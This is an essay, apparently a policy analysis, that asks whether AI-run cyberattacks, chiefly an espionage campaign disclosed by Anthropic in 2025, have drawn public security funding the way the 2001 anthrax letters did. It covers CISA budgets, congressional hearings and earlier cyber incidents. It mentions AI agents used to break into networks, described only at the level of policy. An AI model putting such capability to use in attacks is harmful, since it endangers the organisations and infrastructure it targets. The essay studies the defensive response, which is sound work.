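That vaccine, MVA, was for people whose health made the older smallpox vaccine dangerous. HHS ordered 20 million doses in 2007, and the manufacturer had completed its first delivery by July 2010. When mpox, a related virus, spread in the United States in 2022, health workers used MVA to protect people at risk. The vaccine was available because officials had spent years preparing for a smallpox attack that never came. A purchase aimed at influenza or tuberculosis would have been more likely to prove useful, but it would not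 have helped against mpox.

The benefits in other outbreaks were more mixed. When H1N1 influenza spread in 2009, Congress took $137 million from the BioShield reserve for the response. The reserve helped mainly because the money was already available.

The biodefense program's most visible contribution to the COVID-19 response was the FDA's power under the BioShield law of 2004 to allow emergency use of medical products it had not yet approved. The FDA used it to authorize the first COVID-19 vaccines in December 2020. NIAID had also put the original SARS coronavirus on its biodefense list by 2005, so some of the money supported research on coronaviruses. But stocks of anthrax and smallpox medicine were no use against COVID-19, and more than a million Americans died. It is hard to say how much worse the pandemic would have been without the biodefense program, since companies and governments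 abroad also developed vaccines quickly.

Ebola is a less encouraging example. The CDC had put viral hemorrhagic fevers, including Ebola, in its top bioweapons category by March 2002, but *Mapping the global evidence base of bundibugyo ebolavirus disease* (2026) found fewer than 50 relevant papers a year worldwide between 2007 and 2013. The number rose to about 246 in 2016, after the West African epidemic, and to nearly 800 in 2020, then fell to about 360 in 2022. These counts come from one literature search, and papers are an imperfect measure of research, but they suggest that outbreaks did far more to attract scientists to Ebola than the CDC's listing did.

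### The insider finding and its critics

The letters seemed to come from Islamist terrorists, as they were dated September 11, 2001 and contained the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". The biodefense program took shape while people feared foreign terrorists and hostile states, but the FBI eventually concluded that the sender worked in American biodefense.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against Bruce Ivins. The investigation took seven years and more than 600,000 working hours. Genetic tests led investigators to a flask of anthrax spores that Ivins had created and kept at the Army's biodefense institute, and they ruled out the other people with access to it. They also cited his late hours in the laboratory just before each mailing, and statements of his that they took as signs of guilt. One motive they listed was that his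 life's work seemed likely to fail unless something unexpected happened. If they were right, Ivins may have wanted something like the surge of interest in biodefense that followed the attacks.

Ivins died before any trial, so no court tested the case against him. The FBI had also investigated another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and later cleared him. In 2011, the National Research Council's review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from, and that the link to Ivins's flask was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The FBI and the department published a response the same day, which the department lists among its *Amerithrax Documents*.

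It is less certain that Ivins sent the letters than that the anthrax came from a laboratory. The letters contained the Ames strain, which scientists isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army institute. Nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of it. Even if someone else with access to a laboratory stock sent the letters, the attack would still be a reason to worry about insiders.

Ebright argued that the response to the letters had made such an attack more likely. He said that by 2008 about 400 institutions and 15,000 people had access to live bioweapon agents, 20 to 30 times as many as before, and that each of those people was a possible source of another attack. Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress in October 2007 that the growth in laboratories and the lack of oversight had increased the risk of an epidemic. Other critics worried more about accidents, because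 a rapid expansion brings in many inexperienced staff.

The growth rate is uncertain because nobody had a full count from before the letters. Until 2003, a laboratory had to register only if it sent or received dangerous agents, so one that only kept them could stay off the list (Morse, 2015, *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*). The regulated agents also include toxins and diseases of animals and plants, so the 15,000 people did not all have access to something like anthrax. After the letters, Congress also required the government to check the background of anyone who wanted access, so although more people had access, each may have posed less risk than before.

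Background checks might not have stopped Ivins, who had worked at the Army institute for years. After the FBI named him, officials considered video surveillance, psychological screening and a rule against working alone. C. J. Peters, a virologist who had known Ivins, doubted that screening would have caught him. At the end of 2012, there were still more than 400 registered facilities and over 13,000 people with approved access.

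## What money has followed the AI-run attacks?

In early December 2026, almost thirteen months after Anthropic disclosed the espionage campaign, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had a smaller budget than before. CISA is the main US agency for civilian cyber defense. It defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, hospitals and water utilities, defend theirs, so it is an obvious place for Congress to send money after such an attack. A $100 million program to give those operators AI tools, prompted by attacks on water utilities, was still only a proposal.

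### What Congress heard in December 2025

Two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on December 17, 2025, five weeks after the disclosure. The witnesses were Logan Graham of Anthropic; Royal Hansen, who oversees security engineering at Google; Eddy Zervigon, who runs the encryption company Quantum XChange; and Michael Coates, who invests in security startups. In the House Homeland Security Committee's transcript, no one asks how much money is needed, and no witness proposes a sum. In October 2001, Senator Byrd had asked the health secretary how much money he needed.

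Representative Troy Carter came closest when he asked whether the country was investing enough. Zervigon replied that Congress should spend more on moving federal networks to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand attack by future quantum computers. He repeated the request in writing in 2026. His company sells this kind of protection. Post-quantum encryption addresses a different danger from AI-run attacks, which is that spies will store encrypted data now and read it once they have a powerful enough quantum computer. An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password doesn't need to break the encryption.

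Graham mostly asked for action rather than money, but in a written answer after the hearing he urged Congress to give permanent legal status and resources to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models before release. Coates called for continued investment in automated defenses.

The request with the widest support, a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, would have cost very little. The act gives companies legal protection when they share information about threats, and it was due to expire on January 30, 2026. Hansen and Coates backed a long-term renewal, and Representative Shri Thanedar wanted a ten-year extension. But Congress was still granting short extensions the following autumn. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a temporary spending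 measure had moved the expiry date to December 11.

Several members used the attack to argue about chips. President Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China, and Representative Seth Magaziner asked whether any witness would defend the decision. None did. Export controls cost a government little, because they mainly restrict what companies may sell. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give $414.2 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls. That proposal is hard to attribute to the espionage campaign, since chip controls are years older than the campaign and also have military reasons behind them.

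Others at the hearing worried about losing existing government staff. Representative Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year. Representative Dale Strong, a Republican, asked what the agency should do first "if resources are limited". Graham and Coates put information sharing at or near the top. Hansen wanted to replace old technology, and Zervigon wanted to protect the largest data links. All four accepted the premise that resources would be limited, and none used the question to ask for a larger budget.

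It was also unclear which agency should receive any new money. Representative Morgan Luttrell complained that the departments he spoke to passed the problem to one another and that he couldn't find anyone in charge. Another member asked Graham to name the part of the Department of Homeland Security that had worked well with Anthropic, so the committee could thank it. Graham offered to follow up.

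### CISA's budget for 2026

The argument over CISA's 2026 budget began before the disclosure. The administration had asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, or about 16 percent. According to MeriTalk's *House Panel Softens CISA Budget Cut*, a House subcommittee approved a cut of $134 million instead.

The final bill appeared in January 2026, after the disclosure and the hearing. It gave CISA $2.6 billion, $268 million less than in 2025, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *Homeland Security*. That cut was exactly twice the one the House panel had approved before the attack. The attack didn't necessarily make Congress less generous, because a subcommittee's bill is only an opening position. But after the anthrax letters, the final sum was larger than anything the administration had requested.

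The bill did include $20 million to hire for critical positions at CISA. It also extended a cybersecurity grant program for state and local governments to the end of the fiscal year, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

Even this reduced budget, set in the first budget round after the disclosure, arrived late because of a dispute unrelated to hacking. CISA belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, which also runs immigration enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Releases $65 Billion Homeland Security Bill* (2026) reports that Democrats demanded changes to that enforcement, and the dispute led to a record lapse in the department's annual funding. The lapse ended on April 30, when the department's funding bill became law without money for the two main immigration agencies, according to fedbudgetguy's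 *Homeland Security Appropriations*.

### The proposed cut for 2027

In April 2026, the administration proposed a further cut to CISA's budget for fiscal 2027, but its documents gave different figures. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) reported a cut of $707 million in the budget summary and $361 million in another budget document. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive reported a third figure, $386 million, from CISA's own request.

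The figures probably differ because the documents started from different 2026 budgets. Congress had not passed the 2026 bill when officials prepared the summary, so they used the yearly rate of the last temporary spending law, which had expired. The new total was slightly more than $2 billion, so a cut of $707 million implies a starting budget of at least $2.7 billion. The two smaller figures for the cut imply about $2.4 billion. The administration had requested roughly that amount for 2026, so the smaller figures may compare one request with the next. CISA and its parent department did not answer CyberScoop's questions about the difference.

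The administration wanted to cut CISA's budget by somewhat less than $600 million, measured against the $2.6 billion that Congress later enacted.

The request would eliminate 867 positions, 301 of them already vacant, and leave the agency with 2,865. It would shrink a program in which CISA's staff test infrastructure operators' defenses by about 60 percent, with up to 240 fewer tests. Spending on sensors that look for intruders in those operators' networks would fall by 75 percent, although CISA said better technology would partly make up for this. The request would also cut $29 million from two programs for working with companies on cyber threats, the kind of cooperation Graham and Coates had told Strong to put first. CISA expected to recover that sum through cheaper contracts.

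The request also included some increases, the largest of which was $66 million for a program that monitors federal networks. CISA would also get 53 new coordinators to work with the states. But overall, the request moved the agency toward protecting the federal government and away from helping everyone else.

The budget request shows little sign of a response to AI-run attacks. CyberScoop noticed that the summary described CISA's core mission in the same words as the previous year's, which officials had written before Anthropic disclosed any such attacks. CyberScoop also noticed that the summary proposed closing offices that CISA had already closed.

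The reasons for shrinking CISA were political and predated the attack. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* quoted a person familiar with Trump's thinking, who said the president associates the agency with its former director Chris Krebs and the claim that the 2020 election was secure. This anonymous account is weak evidence, but it fits the budget documents, which included promises to end "weaponization" and close the election security program. Axios also reported that CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025. In 2026, its acting director told employees that the agency planned to hire more than 300 people for critical roles, which would replace only some of those who had left.

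### Where appropriations stand

Congress has again resisted part of the proposed cut. In June 2026, House Republicans released a bill with $2.4 billion for CISA, according to CyberScoop's *Hill Dems hammer GOP for $250M CISA budget cut*. That is well above the request but more than $250 million below the 2026 level, a gap that House Appropriations Committee Democrats criticized in *Republican 2027 Homeland Security Funding Bill Falls Short* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its own Homeland Security bill on November 12.

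Neither version had become law by December 8. A temporary law was funding the department until December 11, and the House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend that funding to March 19, 2027. According to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026), the same measure provides full-year budgets only for Congress, military construction and veterans. CISA would stay on temporary funding, which normally holds agencies near the previous year's rate and prevents them from starting new programs.

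That delay could help CISA. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January, so if the extension passes, they will have a large say in the agency's 2027 budget. *What to expect from Democrats' cybersecurity agenda in Congress* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts expect them to question the administration about CISA and revive cybersecurity grants for struggling local utilities. Trump would still have to sign any spending bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

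Congress's resistance to the cuts was probably not a response to the attack, because the resistance was stronger before the attack was disclosed. Before the disclosure, the House panel rejected nearly three quarters of the cut the administration wanted. After it, Congress rejected a little less than half of the 2026 cut, and the House bill for 2027 would reject roughly half. CISA's budget fell by about 9 percent in 2026 and would fall by about 10 percent more under the House bill. The cuts might have been deeper without the attack, but the figures provide no evidence of that.

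### Water utilities and the AI Cyber Defense Act

The most specific proposal for new money came after a different set of attacks. On September 21, 2026, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the bipartisan AI Cyber Defense Act. Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, reported that a series of cyberattacks on water facilities had inspired the bill.

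Under the bill, CISA would buy access to advanced AI models, let operators of critical infrastructure use them for free to find and repair weaknesses in their systems, and give those operators technical help. Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority. AI developers charge for the use of their models by the token, and Gottheimer argued that many communities could not afford the tokens this work requires.

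The bill would authorize $100 million for 2027 to 2031. If spread evenly, that is $20 million a year, less than a tenth of what CISA lost in 2026. Congress would still have to pass the bill and then appropriate the money. If it funded the program without raising CISA's total budget, the agency would have to take the money from its other work.

There is little reason to call the water attacks AI-run. Starks described no evidence that AI agents had carried them out, and Gottheimer made the more modest claim that "AI didn't create this threat, but it's accelerated it", which is about hacking in general. In the bill, AI is mainly the remedy. An AI agent may still have taken part in some of the attacks, but the public case for the program doesn't depend on that.

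After the Binance theft, commentators similarly called for more security spending before anyone knew whether AI had played a part. Spending on water utilities is also easier to justify to voters, who depend on them, than spending to protect the espionage campaign's targets, which remain unnamed.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy, announced a pilot program in Texas in which companies provide AI and security services to protect water systems. Starks reported criticism that the companies' participation was purely voluntary and that the pilot had no significant budget. The pilot may help the utilities and bring the companies future customers. But the companies can withdraw at any time, and a small utility still needs someone to act on what the AI finds.

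### Money outside CISA

Total US spending on cyber defense may not have fallen with CISA's budget. The military and the intelligence agencies also defend their own networks and pursue foreign hackers, but they publish far less about what this costs. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* would provide them with nearly $1.1 trillion, more than 400 times CISA's budget. If 0.1% of that went to new work on AI-run attacks, the increase would be about four times CISA's 2026 cut. The money could protect military secrets and disrupt foreign hackers, but it would not replace the tests and advice that CISA gives to a local water company.

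Governments outside the United States could also have reacted, since the espionage campaign had targets in several countries. The companies that own most of the networks at risk could have reacted too.

Hansen gave the House subcommittees a clear example of an attack leading a company to spend on its own protection. Chinese hackers broke into Google in 2009, in a campaign that he said had hit 25 companies. Google spoke openly about the break-in and then rebuilt its security from the ground up, on the principle that no user or device should be trusted until it has proved its identity. Hansen did not say what this cost. Some targets of the 2025 espionage campaign may also have spent money on their own protection, but outsiders have no way to tell.

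The best-documented spending in response to the campaign is what Anthropic spent on the improved detection systems it announced with the disclosure. Graham described these systems to Congress as a response to the campaign. Anthropic has not published their cost, much of which was probably the time of existing staff.

Developers also help defenders directly, mostly by giving them tools. Graham said Anthropic had supplied its models to many of the world's largest security companies and released a tool that checks a program's code for weaknesses. Hansen described Google's Big Sleep, which finds unknown flaws in widely used software, and CodeMender, which repairs them. Google had also helped pay for a platform for testing AI safety and set up cybersecurity training clinics with universities and community colleges.

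Most of this work cannot be a response to the espionage campaign. Google had introduced Big Sleep the year before, and the clinics had been running for several years. Developers already had commercial reasons to invest in security, because they can sell defenders models that find flaws. The attack may have led them to do more, but no one at the hearing gave figures that would show an increase.

### Mythos Preview and the warnings of 2026

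In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws at scale. Officials could see the danger without an attack, because an intruder with such a model could find ways into systems faster than their owners could repair them. The release was a demonstration, in the sense used here, and anything governments did afterwards may have been a response to it rather than to the disclosed attacks.

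The Office of the National Cyber Director soon held calls with technology and security leaders about Mythos and similar models, according to Axios. The administration also drafted an executive order under which the Treasury would set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and fixes, with help from CISA, the National Security Agency and the White House. Trump postponed signing it. CISA had a minor part in the response, and one industry source described it as "at the table, not in the game". It did not get early access to Mythos, although other agencies did.

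Two public warnings followed. On June 22, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that advanced AI models would pose a greater risk than expected. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reported that they thought the models could be used in attacks within months. Anthropic had announced an AI-run attack seven months earlier, so the agencies were evidently more worried about what newer models would make possible.

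The other warning, on August 27, was an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reported that they saw little time left to strengthen defenses. The signatories knew the technology well, but some also sell such defenses.

The order of events suggests that Mythos had more influence on officials than the espionage campaign did. For almost five months after the November disclosure, Mythos was not yet on the market. In that time, Congress held a hearing and agreed on a larger cut to CISA than the House panel had wanted, and the administration prepared another cut. The calls with industry, the draft order, the Texas pilot and Gottheimer's bill all came after April.

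That is not proof, because in the same months hackers attacked water utilities and Anthropic published more cases. Officials may also have taken Mythos more seriously because they knew spies had already used an older, weaker Claude model. September 11 and the anthrax letters probably strengthened each other's effect in a similar way.

CISA's plan to hire more than 300 people is hard to attribute to a single cause. Axios described it as a possible change of course amid alarm about Mythos. But the $20 million for critical staff was already in the January bill, three months before the model's release. That is about $67,000 for each of 300 hires, enough to cover a good part of their first year's pay. The agency had also lost so many people that it might have needed to hire even without a new threat.

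### Applying the five tests

The table lists the increases and other help that could count as a response, with their status in the latest accounts.

| Date | Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| From September 2025 | Anthropic's new detection systems | Not published | The company's own spending |
| January 2026 | Hiring for critical positions at CISA | $20 million | Appropriated, in law since April 30 |
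| April 2026 | CISA's monitoring of federal networks | $66 million increase | Proposed |
| By September 2026 | Texas water pilot | No significant budget | Given in kind |
| September 2026 | AI Cyber Defense Act | $100 million over 2027–2031 | Authorization proposed |
| November 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security | $414.2 million in total | Proposed |

All of these came after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, so timing rules out none of them. But in most cases the funders did not cite an attack. The Democrats' summary of the 2026 bill, for example, described the hiring money only as a way to fill critical posts. Anthropic did tie its detection work to the campaign, and Gottheimer tied the AI Cyber Defense Act to the water attacks.

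CISA's two increases are also not new money. The agency's total funding fell by $268 million in the year it received the $20 million for hiring, and the extra $66 million for monitoring is part of a request that would shrink the agency again. In effect, other parts of CISA would pay for both increases. The AI Cyber Defense Act could provide new money, but only if appropriators add its funding to CISA's budget instead of taking it from the existing budget.

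None of the publicly known spending clearly exceeds an earlier trend. CISA's overall funding was falling before the attack and kept falling after it. Nobody outside Anthropic can compare what it spent on detection before and after the attack, because the company has published neither figure. A fast-growing developer would probably have hired more people to look for abuse even without the attack, though perhaps not as soon.

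Nearly all the money would go to finding intruders, repairing weaknesses or staffing the agencies that do this work. The rest would go to controlling exports. Nobody at the December hearing asked for alignment research, and it does not appear in any of these items.

On this evidence, the espionage campaign triggered some spending by Anthropic but no identifiable increase in the US civilian cyber budget. Larger responses may exist in classified budgets, in other countries or inside the targeted companies. If Congress funded the AI Cyber Defense Act with new money, that spending would be a real response to attacks, but mainly to those on the water utilities.

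## How do AI-run attacks differ from the anthrax letters as a reason to spend?

The anthrax letters killed five people. No published account of an AI-run attack reports a death, and Congress learned of the best-known attack from a company's announcement. These and other differences may explain why Congress provided billions of dollars within months in 2001 but has not done so since November 2025.

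### Deaths and stolen data

Stolen data is likely to lead to less public spending than deaths. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2022) showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel news reports of terrorist attacks on critical infrastructure, some of them cyberattacks. The cyberattacks produced strong support for military strikes only when they killed someone. But the study measured support for retaliation, and a person who opposes a military strike may still want hospitals to have better security. *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks* (2019), a review of earlier research, concluded that even nonlethal attacks considerably affect victims' attitudes.

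The biodefense budget reflected officials' fear of a much larger attack as well as the five deaths from the anthrax letters. A funder could reason the same way about AI-run attacks, since an intruder who can copy a hospital's records may also be able to shut down its systems. But the public has not yet seen an AI-run attack do that.

### Victims and evidence

Congress was one of the victims of the 2001 anthrax letters, whereas the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign remain unnamed. An anonymous victim can't testify at a hearing or ask its representative for help, so secrecy will probably hold public spending down. It also prevents customers from demanding better protection.

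The evidence was different too. A laboratory could test the powder in the envelopes, and doctors could diagnose the patients. People argued for years about who had sent the letters, but not about whether there had been an attack. Anthropic, which sells the model, holds the best evidence of the AI's role in the espionage campaign in its own records. An official who would rather not spend money therefore has an easy reason to wait. This obstacle should shrink as other companies confirm parts of later cases. Microsoft did so for one case that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

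### One shock or a series

The anthrax letters arrived within a few weeks of each other and of September 11, so Congress saw them as a single emergency. AI-run attacks have come to light one report at a time, so officials never have to decide right away.

Lithuania's experience suggests that the delay can be long. Vilpišauskas, a political scientist at Vilnius University, studied how the country responded to a growing number of cyberattacks with apparent links to Russia. Lithuania took a decade to build an adequate set of laws and institutions, partly because policymakers didn't understand cybersecurity and gave it little attention or money. The big changes came in 2017 and 2018, after Russia's 2014 aggression against Ukraine had made hacking a national security issue and an election had created an opportunity to change policy. Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022 led only to operational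 changes, perhaps because the main institutions already existed.

### Who buys the protection

Governments are almost the only buyers of smallpox drugs, but banks and airlines already buy network security, and they lose money if intruders get in. This difference should shift spending from public to private budgets more than it reduces the total. Public budgets could therefore show only a small response to AI-run attacks even if private spending rises a lot.

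Governments can also respond to AI-run attacks by ordering companies to protect themselves, which costs the government little. Such an order doesn't help a small water utility that cannot afford to comply, and it doesn't cover the government's own networks, which nobody else will pay to defend.

### Who would receive the money

In 2001, the health department and NIAID were ready to receive money, whereas CISA has been losing staff. This should slow any increase in funding, because appropriators hesitate to fund an agency that may not be able to spend the money, and the administration wants CISA to be smaller.

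Some evidence supports giving the agencies this much weight. *Framing and governing cyber risks*, a study of US federal policy from 1996 to 2018, found that the government's role varied across regulated industries because of institutions and decision-making structures set up early on, not because of how officials described the risk.

Most of these differences point to a smaller public response than in 2001, which is what happened in the first thirteen months. But reasons are easy to find once the outcome is known. Three older computer incidents allow a somewhat better test, because they also killed no one but differed in who was harmed and who owned the networks.

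### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It began to clog the Internet, then mainly a research network of about 60,000 computers. Press accounts said the worm infected about 6,000 of them, but GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) traced this figure to an assumption that every site was as badly affected as MIT. A Harvard researcher thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and estimated the losses at $100,000 to $10 million. The worm destroyed no files and revealed no data.

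The first response took less than two weeks. According to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015), one of the people who had fought the worm wrote a memo recommending a permanent team. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had built the network from which the Internet grew. On November 14, its deputy director for research agreed with the head of the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh to create a team there, which became the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT. When DARPA (1988) announced the team that December, it cited the recent "computer virus" as an example of what the team would respond to.

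CERT meets the tests of timing and of citing the event, and its work was new. It was also very cheap, because the coordination center had only five people, was based at an institute that DARPA already sponsored, and could call on more than 100 outside specialists. DARPA seems to have paid for it without asking Congress for a special appropriation. Other organizations copied the idea, and the Department of Energy began setting up its own team in February 1989.

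So the worm did trigger spending, though only a small sum, and it is a doubtful example of an attack because Morris apparently did not mean to do so much damage. As with the anthrax letters, part of the reason to act was the possibility of a worse event. Computer experts told GAO that a few changes to the program could have caused widespread damage.

### SolarWinds

The closest precedent for the 2025 espionage campaign is the SolarWinds breach, which became public in December 2020. Russian hackers had gained access to as many as 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, which sells network management software. They compromised at least nine federal agencies and 100 companies, according to The Hill's *House approves cyber funds in relief package as officials press for more*. The hackers wanted information, and the public saw no disruption.

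Within weeks, the White House asked Congress for about $10.2 billion for federal technology and cybersecurity. It made the request in *President Biden Announces American Rescue Plan* (2021) on January 20, 2021, the day Joe Biden took office, and the first purpose it listed was "To remediate the SolarWinds breach". The request included $690 million for CISA and $9 billion for a fund that modernizes old government computer systems. The plan as a whole was mainly a COVID-19 relief package.

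In March, Congress gave CISA $650 million, or 94 percent of the request. The modernization fund got $1 billion of the $9 billion Biden had wanted. CISA may have fared better because it could use the money quickly. Federal News Network reported that the agency already knew where the money would go, starting with sensors to detect intruders in federal agencies' networks. Congress may also have cut the modernization fund more because the request was so much larger.

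Lawmakers cited SolarWinds and other incidents. By the time the House gave final approval on March 10, Chinese hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software, and someone had apparently tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, Florida. Neither incident can explain the January request, which came before the public knew about them. The request's second stated purpose was to protect COVID-19 vaccine distribution from hackers.

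The money also depended on a larger bill to carry it, a relief package of about $1.9 trillion that passed along party lines for reasons that had little to do with hacking. The House had left the money out of its first version. The anthrax money had similarly come from an emergency fund that Congress created for another disaster. After Anthropic's disclosure in 2025, the obvious place for new money was a Homeland Security bill that was already cutting CISA's budget.

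CISA's officials used the occasion to ask for more money. On the day of the House vote, its acting director told appropriators that the $650 million was a "down payment". Eric Goldstein, who led the agency's cybersecurity work, couldn't give a figure when asked how much the country should spend. Representative Dutch Ruppersberger replied that it would probably "knock our socks off". Biden's next regular budget request would have raised CISA's annual funding by $110 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, wrote to senators in support of a further increase.

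Espionage can therefore lead to new spending even when it does no visible harm. But in 2020 the spies had broken into the US government's own networks. Federal agencies could examine those networks themselves, so Congress did not have to rely on a report from a company with something to sell. The government also owned the networks, so it could not leave the cost to someone else.

### Colonial Pipeline

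In May 2021, criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, and 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline shut down for days. Drivers in much of the Southeast faced gasoline shortages. The victim was publicly known, and people could see the harm without reading a technical report. If visible harm mattered most, this attack should have led to more federal spending than SolarWinds did.

Its clearest result was regulation. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, also oversees pipeline security. Twenty days after the shutdown, TSA's *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators* (2021) announced that operators of critical pipelines would have to report cyber incidents to CISA, keep a cybersecurity coordinator available at all hours, and, within 30 days, look for gaps in their defenses and report the results. The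 secretary of homeland security cited the attack in the announcement. On July 20, TSA issued a second directive requiring specific protections. The companies paid most of the cost of these rules.

Six months after the pipeline shutdown, Congress created a $1 billion grant program to help state and local governments protect their networks. The program had been proposed before the attack, so the timing doesn't show that the attack led to it.

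| Date | Step | Amount | Attacks that supporters cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2020 | House passes the first version | $400 million a year | Ransomware in Baltimore, Atlanta and other cities |
| May 12, 2021 | Sponsors introduce a new version | $500 million a year | Attacks on schools, police, courts and libraries |
| July 20, 2021 | House passes the new version | $500 million a year | Colonial Pipeline and two other companies, then attacks on local governments |
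| August 2021 | Senate passes the program in an infrastructure bill | $1 billion over four years | Attacks on Tulsa and on a Michigan county |

Supporters had plenty of local examples in the 2020 debate, according to the U.S. Congress's record. Atlanta had spent $7.2 million recovering from a single attack, and Baltimore expected to spend more than $18 million. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Members Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Help State and Local Governments* (2021) came out five days after the pipeline shut down and quotes seven sponsors of the new bill, none of whom mentions the pipeline.

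When the House debated the bill in July, Representative Yvette Clarke began with the ransomware attacks on Colonial Pipeline, the meat producer JBS and the software company Kaseya, then turned to the local governments that the bill was for, according to the Congressional Record (2021). Representative Sheila Jackson Lee, presenting a different cybersecurity bill that day, told the House that its original version dated from before the Colonial and SolarWinds attacks. StateScoop's *House passes state and local cyber grant bill, again* described the grant program as a longtime priority of the states' chief information officers.

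The amount didn't grow either. The *State and Local Cybersecurity Improvement Act* (2021), part of the final law, provides an average of $250 million a year, less than the $400 million the House had approved before the attack. The attack may still have helped the program pass, since the 2020 version never became law. But a large infrastructure bill was moving through Congress at the same time, which explains the timing at least as well.

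The same law also authorized a smaller item more closely connected to the pipeline: $100 million over five years for a fund to help victims of major cyberattacks. Senator Gary Peters' office said in *Peters Provisions to Strengthen Cybersecurity Pass Senate* that attacks such as the pipeline breach had shown the urgent need to secure critical systems. Yet Biden's budget request in April 2021, a month before the shutdown, had already included $20 million for a fund of the same name, exactly one-fifth of the law's five-year total.

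The pipeline attack quickly led to new rules and perhaps sped up some spending that others had already proposed. The SolarWinds attack more plausibly led to new federal spending, even though hardly anyone outside government and the security industry noticed it directly. The most likely explanation is that the government pays to repair its own networks but regulates those that others own.

### Which comparison predicts better?

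The cyber cases suggest that an AI-run attack would bring CISA a few hundred million dollars if intruders got into federal systems, and would lead mostly to rules if they got into private ones. Going by the anthrax letters, one would instead expect a budget several times larger within a year or two.

Events since November 2025 look more like the cyber cases. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign mentions foreign governments and companies but no US agency, so judging by SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline, a large federal appropriation was never likely. The AI Cyber Defense Act also fits this pattern, because many of the water utilities it would help are publicly owned and can't afford the protection. It would provide $100 million over five years, the same amount as the 2021 response fund.

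Even a forecast based on the cyber cases would have been too optimistic about CISA, which gained money after SolarWinds but lost it after the AI-run espionage campaign. The choice of targets explains why CISA's funding didn't rise, but the cut had more to do with the administration's hostility to the agency. While that hostility lasts, an attack on several federal agencies might not bring CISA much more money, and Congress could fund the military or the intelligence agencies instead.

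The anthrax comparison would be more useful if an AI-run attack killed people, for example by disabling a hospital or a water system. Congress might then react as it did in 2001. But companies would still buy most of the security, and regulation would still be a cheaper option than it was for vaccines, so a smaller, shorter increase in public spending seems more likely than a repeat of the biodefense budget.

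An attack seems much more likely to get an existing proposal through Congress than to produce a new one. The health department's requests in 2001, the grant program in 2021 and probably parts of the SolarWinds package all drew on plans that predated the attacks.

### The problem of selected cases

The Morris worm, SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline are famous partly because governments reacted to them, so, like the *Exxon Valdez* spill, they are a weak guide to what such events usually lead to. Winterton, in a dissertation on US cybersecurity, chose incidents that several respected sources considered important and that had implications for federal policy. That selection makes sense for studying how important incidents affect a political system, but it would be a bad way to estimate the chance that the next incident will lead to spending, because it leaves out the incidents that officials ignored.

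Three cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline differ in who owned the networks, whether the attackers were spies or criminals, and which bills Congress was debating. They occurred within six months of each other, and the same president and Congress dealt with both. Ownership is a plausible explanation, but it rests on one comparison.

To build a fuller sample, a researcher could select incidents by size before looking at what happened to budgets, taking every intrusion since 2000 that affected more than a set number of people or cost more than a set sum. Overviews by the Congressional Research Service could supply some candidates, including a 2024 computer glitch that disrupted transport and commerce, though no attacker caused it. For each incident, the researcher would record the date of disclosure, the harm, who owned the network and whether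 the victim was public.

The spending data would need to cover several years of requests and appropriations before and after each incident, for every agency that might have received money. It would also need earlier drafts of each bill, because the final text of the 2021 grant program doesn't show that the House had passed a version before the pipeline attack. It would need to include rules and private spending too. Otherwise, an attack that made companies spend billions on their own defenses would count as having no effect.

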